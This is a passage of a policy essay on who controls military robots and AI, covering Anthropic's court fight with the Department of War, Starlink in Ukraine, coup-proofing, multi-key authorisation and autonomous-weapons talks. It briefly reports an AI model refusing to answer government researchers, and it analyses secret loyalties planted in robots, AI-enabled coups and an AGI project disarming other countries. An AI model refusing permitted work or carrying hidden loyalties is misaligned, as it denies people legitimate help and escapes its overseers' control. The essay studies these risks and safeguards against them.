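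Foundation, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024, wants its humanoids to fight. Its robot, Phantom, is about as tall as an average man and is meant for both factories and war. One of its founders, a former marine, argues that countries have a moral duty to send robots into danger instead of soldiers. The company says it sent two Phantoms to Ukraine for trials in early 2026 and hopes to build tens of thousands of robots by the end of 2027. Start-ups often miss such targets, and nobody has shown that a humanoid fights better than a cheap tracked vehicle. But if armies do want armed humanoids, the restraint of six other companies will mainly have reduced Foundation's competition.

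Companies can also withdraw their pledges. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the promise from its published principles. Hyundai Motor Group has controlled Boston Dynamics since 2021 and also owns a maker of battle tanks. Hyundai could reverse the robot pledge by changing Boston Dynamics' policy.

### Anthropic's refusal

The best-documented case of a company refusing a government concerns AI software, and both sides have had to explain themselves in court. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the military signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations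 and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough to direct lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Anthropic objected on moral grounds too, saying that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose.

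Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

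The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the United States had never publicly applied this label to an American company. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

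Its later conduct does not suggest that it feared a saboteur. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" and sent new contract language. The military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws.

Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later abandoned this claim. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the military, the company cannot alter it, switch it off or read what users ask it. The department also tests each new model before use. Anthropic therefore relied on the department's promise to observe its two prohibitions, and could not check whether the department kept that promise. A robot maker that could send updates to robots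 already in use would have much more power than Anthropic had, and an army would have better grounds for Michael's fear.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had based its designation on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against court interference in military supply during a war.

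Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the company's constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the law in her case covers sabotage by an adversary, and that nothing suggested Anthropic was one. She stressed that the Department of War could choose whichever AI supplier it liked, but it could not impose sweeping penalties on a critic.

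On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law covering manipulation by "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*), and the majority concluded that a supplier could be a risk without meaning harm. The majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit military operations, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law required hostile intent too.

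According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on two incidents. In one, Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. This appears to be a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had since helped fix the problem. In the other, Anthropic reportedly said that a planned operation would break its terms. Lin, who had seen evidence of what may be the same episode, described it more mildly. An Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a contractor, and Amodei had then assured the department that he did not object.

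The judges also disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government had acted because of what Anthropic said in public, while the appeals court thought it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The second reading is more worrying for other companies in one respect, because a company can stay quiet about its restrictions but has to refuse something to maintain them.

Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider ban, but the military may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts and those of its suppliers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk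 Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed it on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

### Should a supplier decide?

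Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026) makes a more measured form of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company selling the military a system its missions depend on and then keeping control over lawful uses of it.

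This argument is serious because officers who misuse a weapon answer to courts martial, ministers and ultimately voters, while a supplier answers to none of them and knows little about the operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to phone for permission if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, an officer under attack might have had to wait for an executive in San Francisco to approve one.

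However, government lawyers usually decide first what counts as lawful, and often in secret. The National Security Agency relied on such legal advice for years to collect the records of most Americans' telephone calls. A leak revealed this in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. The telephone companies had handed over the records, although a company that refused would have been defending the law against the government's interpretation of it.

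The argument also does not justify everything the government did. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the military could buy something else if Claude did not suit it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The military did not need to forbid a caterer at an army base from using Claude for its accounts.

Michael has since described the disagreement more broadly, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The only restrictions in the court record are the two that Anthropic refused to give up in the talks.

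### What Anthropic's rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI stated in July that its military contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. As written, these limits are at least as strict as those that led the government to blacklist Anthropic.

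The wording of the contract may explain why the government accepted OpenAI's safeguards. The passages that OpenAI published after signing allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, and the department can change its own policy. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since his company had just lost the customer to OpenAI. OpenAI also said that it would run its models on its own cloud systems with its own staff involved. If it does, it can observe and block misuse in a way that Anthropic could not.

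Google and Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted terms that permit any lawful use. The Department of War therefore had several replacements for Claude within a few months, and Anthropic's refusal probably did little to reduce what the military can do with AI.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine had no comparable replacement for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. Its army came to depend on Starlink within weeks of the Russian invasion in February 2022, and many of the army's ground robots now receive commands through the service.

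In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea and lost contact with them because Starlink did not work there. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage during the attack. Musk replied that coverage near Crimea had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. He also said that American sanctions prevented him from turning it on without government approval. Isaacson accepted the correction.

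In July 2025, Reuters reported a second episode, in which Musk ordered Starlink coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the autumn of 2022 and troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and Musk had earlier denied ever turning the service off for Ukraine. The Crimean episode is less disputed, and in either version of it, a businessman no Ukrainian had elected decided whether a country at war could carry out an attack.

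SpaceX has also used this power in Ukraine's favour. In February 2026, after Russian forces began guiding drones with smuggled Starlink terminals, it worked with the Ukrainian government to block every terminal in the country that was not on an approved list. Many Russian units lost their connection. This safeguard against misuse was very effective because one company could switch off any terminal it chose.

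### Would wider ownership help?

Spreading ownership might address the problem of a single owner making the decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar proposal for companies that build artificial general intelligence in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He suggests that one or more corporations should develop it, with shares open to investors around the world, stronger rules of corporate governance, and protection against seizure by governments. A government would set a framework for responsible development, with international agreements added where these are desirable and feasible.

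Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", though the status quo resembles it only imperfectly. He does not claim great confidence in it and offers it for comparison with alternatives such as a government crash programme. One advantage, according to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, is that it relies on property rights, which people have tested far more thoroughly than any newly designed institution. Foreign governments could also buy shares, which might give them less reason to race against the leading company.

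For robots, the model has the same weakness as Sanders's public fund, since shareholders do not command the fleet. Their votes may also have little effect, because many technology companies give some shares more votes than others. If a founder holds 13 of every 100 shares, and each of his shares has ten votes while everyone else's has one, he casts 130 votes and the others cast 87, so he controls 60% of the vote. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in roughly this way.

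Equal votes help less than one might expect. If one person holds 25% of the shares, about the stake that Musk wanted in Tesla, and thousands of small investors hold the rest, many of them will not vote. If half of their shares go unused, only 62.5% of all shares are voted, and the large holder needs just over 31.25% to win. He therefore needs only about one in six of the votes that small investors cast. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had described the underlying problem by 1932. As the number of shareholders grows, each has less reason to supervise the managers, who become more powerful.

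Even active shareholders work too slowly to control a robot fleet. They meet once a year and vote on directors, pay and a few proposals, whereas a chief executive could take seconds to order a fleet to block a road. Boards could adopt rules that require several directors to approve dangerous orders, which is compatible with Bostrom's call for stronger corporate governance. But the protection would then come from those rules, however many shareholders the company had.

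Wide ownership would still leave out everyone who owns no shares, even people who live near the robots. If the fleet had foreign investors, confiscating it might damage the host government's relations with their home countries, but the investors could hardly stop the government.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The new shareholders may admire Anthropic's two restrictions, or they may want the company to drop them to win back the military's business.

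### What a refusal is worth

Anthropic's refusal did move a question about surveillance and autonomous weapons from private contract talks into the courts and newspapers, where judges, former officials and competitors had to take a position. OpenAI now says it supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses of AI. Legislators can act only on problems they know about, and suppliers often learn of them first.

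A company's refusal can also fail because another company takes the work. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Other companies took over and the programme grew. Replacing a supplier would take longer for robots than for software, since the new supplier needs a factory, but armies usually plan years ahead and can pay for one.

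Commercial pressure weakens the companies still willing to refuse. Anthropic told the court that the full set of government measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the measures. It could withstand this because most of its customers were civilian and investors were eager to buy its shares. A small robotics firm that sold mainly to the army would probably have given in or gone bankrupt. Companies may now avoid safeguards that the department might dislike, as the former officials argued in a brief reported by MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

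Governments can also compel a company by law. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case when an outside firm unlocked the phone, so the courts never settled how far such orders can go. China's intelligence law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Chinese firms make nearly all the world's humanoids, so most manufacturers probably could not refuse their own government for long, whatever commitments they have signed.

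A company head's lack of a public mandate matters more when the government has no other supplier. Nobody elected Amodei or Musk. The military could replace Claude, so Amodei had no power to stop an operation, but Ukraine had no alternative to Musk's satellites. A company's refusal is easiest to defend when the government has other suppliers, but that is also when it has the least effect. If an army depended on one company for all its robots, the head of that company could veto what the army did, and voters would have no way to remove him.

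## Dividing control among several authorities

A country could forbid private robot armies and still divide control of its own robots. It could split them among several forces, require its legislature to approve their use, buy them from competing suppliers and limit how many one person may command. A president who wanted to misuse the robots would then need help from people he did not choose. The drawback is that he would also need their help to defend the country from attack, which could slow the response.

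### Governors and legislatures

American soldiers already answer to different authorities. The president commands the regular army, while each state's National Guard normally answers to its governor. But federal law lets the president take over a state's Guard in some circumstances. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used his Guard to keep nine black pupils out of a high school in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered the school to admit them. President Eisenhower put the whole Arkansas Guard under federal command and sent paratroopers to escort the pupils in. In June 2025 President Trump took command of about 4,000 members of California's Guard over the governor's objection, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles.

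Eisenhower used this power against a governor who was defying the law. But a president who planned to break the law could use it too, so state forces are a weak check on him. Guard members can delay carrying out a federal order they dislike, but a president might be able to take over a state's robots just by changing the passwords. State robots would be a stronger check if only the governor could unlock them, but then Eisenhower would have had to fight Arkansas's robots or give in to the governor.

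Some countries require legislative consent for military action. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that the government needs parliament's approval to send soldiers into armed operations abroad. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must bring the troops home if parliament then refuses. An American law of 1973 is weaker. It requires the president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. In 2011 American forces kept taking part in the bombing of Libya after the deadline without authorisation. The Obama administration argued that this did not count as hostilities, partly because no American ground troops were involved and American forces faced little danger.

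A government with robot soldiers could say the same about almost any war. A law requiring consent for the use of robots would therefore have to apply based on how much force they use, regardless of whether anyone on the government's side is at risk. It would also have to cover operations at home, where a ruler is most likely to use robots to stay in power.

### Counterbalancing

Rulers who counterbalance their armies usually keep presidential guards, militarised police or secret services outside the army's chain of command, so that no force can seize power alone.

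Erica De Bruin of Hamilton College has studied whether counterbalancing works. She says in *6+1 Questions* (2021) that she compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources. The data, which she presents in *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021), cover 1960 to 2010 and include who supervised each force, how it recruited and what equipment it had. These details let her identify the forces that could oppose the army.

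Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) finds that they are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with separate armed forces. One plausible reason is that plotters find it harder to win over other forces in advance, because the heads of separate forces rarely meet, while officers within one army can meet without arousing suspicion. Another is that members of a separate force may resist because they expect a new regime to demote or disband them. De Bruin looked at sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve of which failed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she found that the threat of resistance mattered much more than the difficulty of coordinating.

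However, counterbalancing does not seem to deter coup attempts. De Bruin finds no fewer attempts against rulers who use it, and the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force. Soldiers may resent a new force that takes their money and status. But rulers who already fear a coup are also more likely to create one, and De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot rule out this explanation. The type of force seems to matter. New popular militias and intelligence services were associated with more attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no statistically significant effect. Ghana fits this distinction poorly, since the army overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 after he had built up a presidential guard.

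An invented example shows how a new guard force could lead to enough extra coup attempts to offset most of the protection it gives a ruler. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of a coup attempt in a given year and half of attempts succeed, so its ruler has a 2% chance of losing power this way. If the new force cuts the success rate to 30% but raises the chance of an attempt to 6%, the ruler's risk falls only to 1.8%. The chance of a failed attempt rises from 2% to 4.2%.

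Failed coups can be worse for the population than successful ones. De Bruin finds that a coup attempt is more likely to escalate into civil war if the country has an armed counterweight to the army. In Sudan, for example, a paramilitary group of about 100,000 called the Rapid Support Forces tried to overthrow the head of the military government, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, on 15 April 2023, according to Matthews in *Sudan's Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?*. They seized the state broadcaster and attacked the presidential palace but failed to capture al-Burhan, who rallied the army. The two sides blame each other for starting the fighting, and the war has since driven more than ten million people from their homes. The German research institute GIGA traces the conflict to a plan to merge the paramilitaries into the army. Countries that divide control of their robots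 may face the same danger if they later try to reunify it.

The economist Jerg Gutmann also doubts that counterbalancing prevents coups. In a short review of De Bruin's book, he says that his own research left him unimpressed and that he would like to see whether her results on coup success hold up under other measures of counterbalancing.

### Rival forces of machines

De Bruin's results apply only partly to robots. On her evidence, counterbalancing works mainly because people in the rival force expect to lose something if the coup succeeds. Robots have no careers to protect, but their officers do, so a robot guard might still resist a coup if its officers could give it orders without anyone else's approval. These officers would be few, though, which would make them easier for plotters to arrest or bribe.

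The costs might change too. Robots would not resent a rival force, so a country whose forces were all robots might avoid some of the extra coup attempts. The changeover could be dangerous, though, because human soldiers who expected robots to replace them would have good reason for resentment. Fighting between two robot forces might also last longer than a human civil war, because neither side would run out of willing soldiers while its factories kept working.

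Separate commands also offer little protection if the forces' robots run the same software. An engineer who could update both the army's robots and the guard's would in effect command both forces, even if their generals were bitter rivals.

De Bruin studied traditional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. She did not study self-coups, in which a leader already in office takes power he has no right to. Counterbalancing may even help a leader carry out a self-coup, since the rival forces often report to him. In Sudan, for example, both forces were formally under al-Burhan. Splitting a country's robots between an army and a presidential guard would not stop a president who commanded both. To restrain him, at least one force would have to answer to somebody he cannot dismiss.

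In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought tentatively suggests another division, in which fully autonomous weapons could operate abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers could deal with an insurrection by citizens. Soldiers could then still refuse orders when refusal matters most. But someone would have to decide whether a crowd contained foreign invaders, and a president could lie about it.

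### A cap on command and several suppliers

Forethought also suggests that junior officers should each command a small group of robots, so that a general could direct a large force only through human subordinates. A legal cap on the number of robots per commander would make this binding.

Suppose that 2,000 robots could seize a capital while the rest of the army stood by. A plotter would need to recruit one commander if each commander's robots were capped at 2,000, two if the cap were 1,000, and four if it were 500. Suppose also that each commander he approaches has a 10% chance of joining, a 45% chance of refusing but keeping quiet, and a 45% chance of refusing and reporting him. Since he can ask someone else after a quiet refusal, his chance of finding one recruit before anyone reports him is 10/55, or about 18%. His chance of recruiting enough commanders falls to about 3% with a cap of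 1,000 and about 0.1% with a cap of 500.

The calculation assumes that the plotter cannot tell who is on his side, but a president who appointed the commanders might know. The cap would also be useless if headquarters could send orders directly to every robot, as it could if the officers were only there to watch. Even so, a cap seems easy to adopt, because armies already organise their soldiers in a similar way.

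Legislators could apply the same cap to company executives. A delivery firm could then own 50,000 robots if it divided them among enough independent managers, though it would be hard to verify that the managers were independent. Forethought argues that general-purpose robots need similar safeguards to military ones if somebody could quickly convert them to military use.

Buying robots from several suppliers would protect an army against secret loyalties. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of delivering robots with a secret loyalty. If the army buys from one supplier, there is a 5% chance that all its robots have a secret loyalty. If it buys equal numbers from five independent suppliers, the chance that at least some of its robots have a secret loyalty rises to 23%, but the chance that most of them do falls to about 0.1%. Even if most were disloyal, they might serve different people.

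The suppliers would not be independent if they all used the same AI model, so Forethought recommends that AI systems from several developers design and pilot the robots. Systems from different developers could also monitor one another. For an army, the drawbacks of using several suppliers would be incompatible spare parts and smaller production runs. A small country might struggle to find even two suppliers that did not depend on the same foreign factories.

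### Five keyholders

Forethought's alternative to small commands is shared authorisation, in which many robots can act as one force but several people must approve their orders. Larger changes of strategy could need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. The main choice is how many approvals to require.

In a hypothetical system with five keyholders, each has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse the robots, independently of the others. Each also has a 10% chance of being unreachable when a lawful order is urgent, and those who can be reached always approve lawful orders.

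| Keys required | Misuse possible | Lawful order blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse the robots, the chance that all five are honest is 0.9^5, or 59%. A rule that requires only one key therefore leaves a 41% chance of misuse. If the rule requires three keys, the chance falls to about 0.86% (0.81% that exactly three keyholders are willing, 0.045% that exactly four are and 0.001% that all five are). If each keyholder also has a 10% chance of being unreachable, the chance that at least three are unreachable is the same 0.86%.

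Requiring approval from three of five keyholders looks like a good compromise, but it would work much less well if an enemy bombed offices and jammed telephones. If each keyholder independently had a 30% chance of being unreachable, the rule would block a lawful order 16% of the time. An army could require fewer approvals for purely defensive action, but governments have often described their attacks as defence.

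The probability of misuse also depends on whether the keyholders judge independently. If a crisis makes all five willing to misuse the robots on one occasion in 20, and they judge independently the rest of the time, the chance of misuse under the three-key rule rises to 5.8%. Keyholders with different employers and sources of information would be less likely to panic together.

Appointments are the scheme's weakest point. Suppose the president wants to misuse the robots and has given one of the five keys to a loyal friend. He needs two of the other four keyholders to agree, and the chance that at least two are willing is 5.2%. With two loyal friends, he needs only one of the remaining three, and the chance rises to 27%. If he appoints three friends, he can always misuse the robots, even though the scheme still has five keys and looks as safe as before.

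A leader who can dismiss keyholders does not need to choose compliant ones at the start, because he can replace those who refuse. On 20 October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned. His deputy also refused, and the third-ranking official at the Justice Department carried out the order. The refusals helped cause a public outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August. A coup with robots, however, might be over before the public could react.

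Different bodies should therefore choose the keyholders. For example, the president, the legislature, the opposition, the supreme court and the state governors could each appoint one for a fixed term. No body could dismiss another's appointee. A party that controlled several of these bodies could still collect three keys, but it would need to win more than one election or wait for judges to retire.

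### One AI project or several

If robots run on advanced AI, dividing control over them depends as much on how many organisations develop that AI as on how many generals command the robots. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares how a single centralised project and several competing ones would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

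A single project would face no Western competitors, so it would have less reason to neglect safety in order to be first. But regulation could also slow down competing companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine one another's products and want to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which it could later use to pause for safety work. But China might centralise as well, bureaucracy might slow the American project down, and a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would be hard to pause.

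Security is similarly uncertain. A single project has fewer systems to defend and could get more help from the government, but it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. A very large project might even have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that centralisation would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct or find a secret loyalty, and a project without competitors would have little reason to sell its best systems to others. The project would also become closely tied to the government, since there is only one president to deal with. The government could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough. Competitors are a more reliable check, because a company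 that keeps its best systems to itself loses customers to them.

They tentatively conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because of the risks from concentrated power. They call this conclusion very uncertain, but warn against being very confident that centralising would be good. Much depends on how one weighs the risk of a dictatorship at home against the risk of losing a race to a dictatorship abroad, which they do not claim to have settled.

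For robots, the argument about power seems stronger than the argument about racing. A state monopoly on robots does not require all AI development to be in one project. But if a government combined the two, one organisation would write the software for every robot, and outsiders might be unable to check that software for secret loyalties.

### A project run by several governments

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion because it starts from a more extreme scenario. In that scenario, people can make AI reliably follow instructions, and AGI quickly improves itself until it is far more capable than any human. The first project to build AGI would decide whom the AGI obeys, and the obvious choice would be the project's own governing board. The project could then automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm every other country, perhaps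 without bloodshed. Its board would in effect be a world government, even if nobody had planned one.

If this is a serious possibility, the project's constitution matters more than its commercial success. The note argues that a government should lead the project because company boards were not designed to exercise political power, and a chief executive could outwit or ignore the board. A government would probably seize a private project eventually, and in a hurry. Several governments should share control, so that if one turns authoritarian the others can oppose it.

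The note would limit membership to democracies, partly because the United States is unlikely to accept a global vote. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, with larger countries getting more. The shares would be fixed because AI might let a country increase its population very quickly, including with digital citizens, and so win control if votes depended on population. The arrangement would expire after some years, and members would then negotiate a permanent one with the help of better AI. Countries outside the project would get large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, so that they had less reason to attack.

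The note presents all this as unfinished work. It claims only that the scenario makes these features more desirable than they would otherwise be, not that they are best all things considered. This largely removes the conflict with Hadshar and Davidson, because someone who expects AI to improve gradually and competitors to keep up can accept the reasoning and still prefer several projects.

Part of the case for excluding most of humanity depends on a questionable way of counting. According to the note, going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases moral diversity by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. But the second step adds billions more people than the first. Counting in orders of magnitude is reasonable if each extra person adds less diversity of opinion than the last, but people outside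 the coalition might care more about having a say over the army than about adding diversity.

Weighted votes may also give one country full control. If the United States held 51 of 100 votes and a simple majority decided, its partners could never outvote it. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need 16 of their votes. Even then, if the computers and robots were on American soil, the United States could ignore the votes. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed partly because neither superpower would give up its own protection first, and a shared AI project could face the same problem.

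An interim arrangement will end on time only if those who benefit from it agree. The note's precedent is Intelsat, an organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American partner began with 61% of the shares and accepted a smaller share under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. This is encouraging, but satellites gave the United States little power to coerce the other members, so it had less to lose by sharing control than a country with powerful robots would.

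NATO's jointly owned radar planes, whose crews come from many member countries, are a closer precedent for a shared robot fleet. In 2011 Germany withdrew its crew members from flights over the Mediterranean because it did not want to take part in the war in Libya. The other members kept flying, but if enough of them had also withdrawn their crews, the planes would have stayed on the ground. A robot fleet has no crews to withdraw, so each country would need its own key.

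### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have also discussed limiting their own weapons by treaty. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, after more than ten years of talks about autonomous weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. This definition excludes remote-controlled robots, however powerful they are.

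A group of government experts had already agreed on what an international instrument might contain, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a mandate to finish such negotiations in one year. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the three objected mainly to making the rules binding. Because the convention works by consensus, any one of them could have blocked a treaty.

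The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Negotiators had argued for hours that night over a few words, the Greek news site InfoCom reports. The compromise gives the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the path to one was "still open", according to A News. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

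The consensus rule makes governments as a whole look less willing to limit their robots than they are. But the countries that objected include some of the largest arms producers, and a treaty without them would leave out many of the weapons it was meant to control. Some observers and former military officials now suggest preparing for talks outside the convention, so that no single country has a veto. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines took this route in 1997 and won over most of the world, though not the United States, Russia or China. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they feared they might need the mines. Governments gave up chemical weapons more readily, partly because those weapons were of little use to a modern army.

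Even a binding protocol might do little to protect citizens from their own government. The convention covers armed conflicts, and its amended text excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so a government could obey it while using robots to break up a demonstration. The campaigners' proposals also concern how weapons choose targets, and would not limit how many robots one person commands.

National legislatures could set that limit without waiting for international talks in Geneva. A rule that three people must approve an order does not require a country to give up any robots or to trust a foreign government to do the same. Generals may still object that the rule would slow them down in a war, and the calculation with five keyholders suggests that this objection is reasonable if an enemy can cut off several keyholders at once.

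## Safeguards built into the machines

A law can require three officials to approve an order, but it has little effect if the robots obey anyone with the password. Engineers can build the rule into the machines so that they don't act on an order without the approvals. Such devices have guarded American nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Each such device has a key, which may be a code, a secret number or just permission to change a setting, and whoever holds the key can lift the restriction.

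| Device | What it prevents | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | Use by thieves, or by officers without authority | Whoever issues the codes |
| Two-person rule | One person acting alone | The two people on duty, and whoever chose them |
| Geographic limit | Use outside a set area | Whoever can redraw the map |
| Remote shutdown | Further use after theft or misuse | Whoever can send the stop signal |
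| Signed software updates | Software from an outsider | Whoever has the signing key |
| Tamper-evident log | Secret changes to the record of orders | Whoever keeps a copy outside the chain of command |

### Fitting the devices to robots

A nuclear bomb can stay locked for decades because nobody needs it day to day, but an army may need its robots every morning to carry supplies. Engineers would therefore have to lock only some of the robots' functions. For example, the robots might need a code only to fire a weapon or to move in groups of more than 50.

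The two-person rule stops a single disloyal or deranged officer from acting alone. In the underground control rooms of America's land-based missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A robot fleet could require two officers at separate terminals to enter any order to use force. The rule is weaker if one officer is the other's boss, or if both have stopped checking, as the airmen at Minot Air Force Base had in 2007.

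Geographic limits could keep combat robots out of the country's own cities, where a plotter would most want them. The drone maker DJI used to sell drones that would not fly into restricted areas, such as those around airports. In January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. DJI made the change because it had decided that pilots should be responsible for where they flew, not because the technology had failed.

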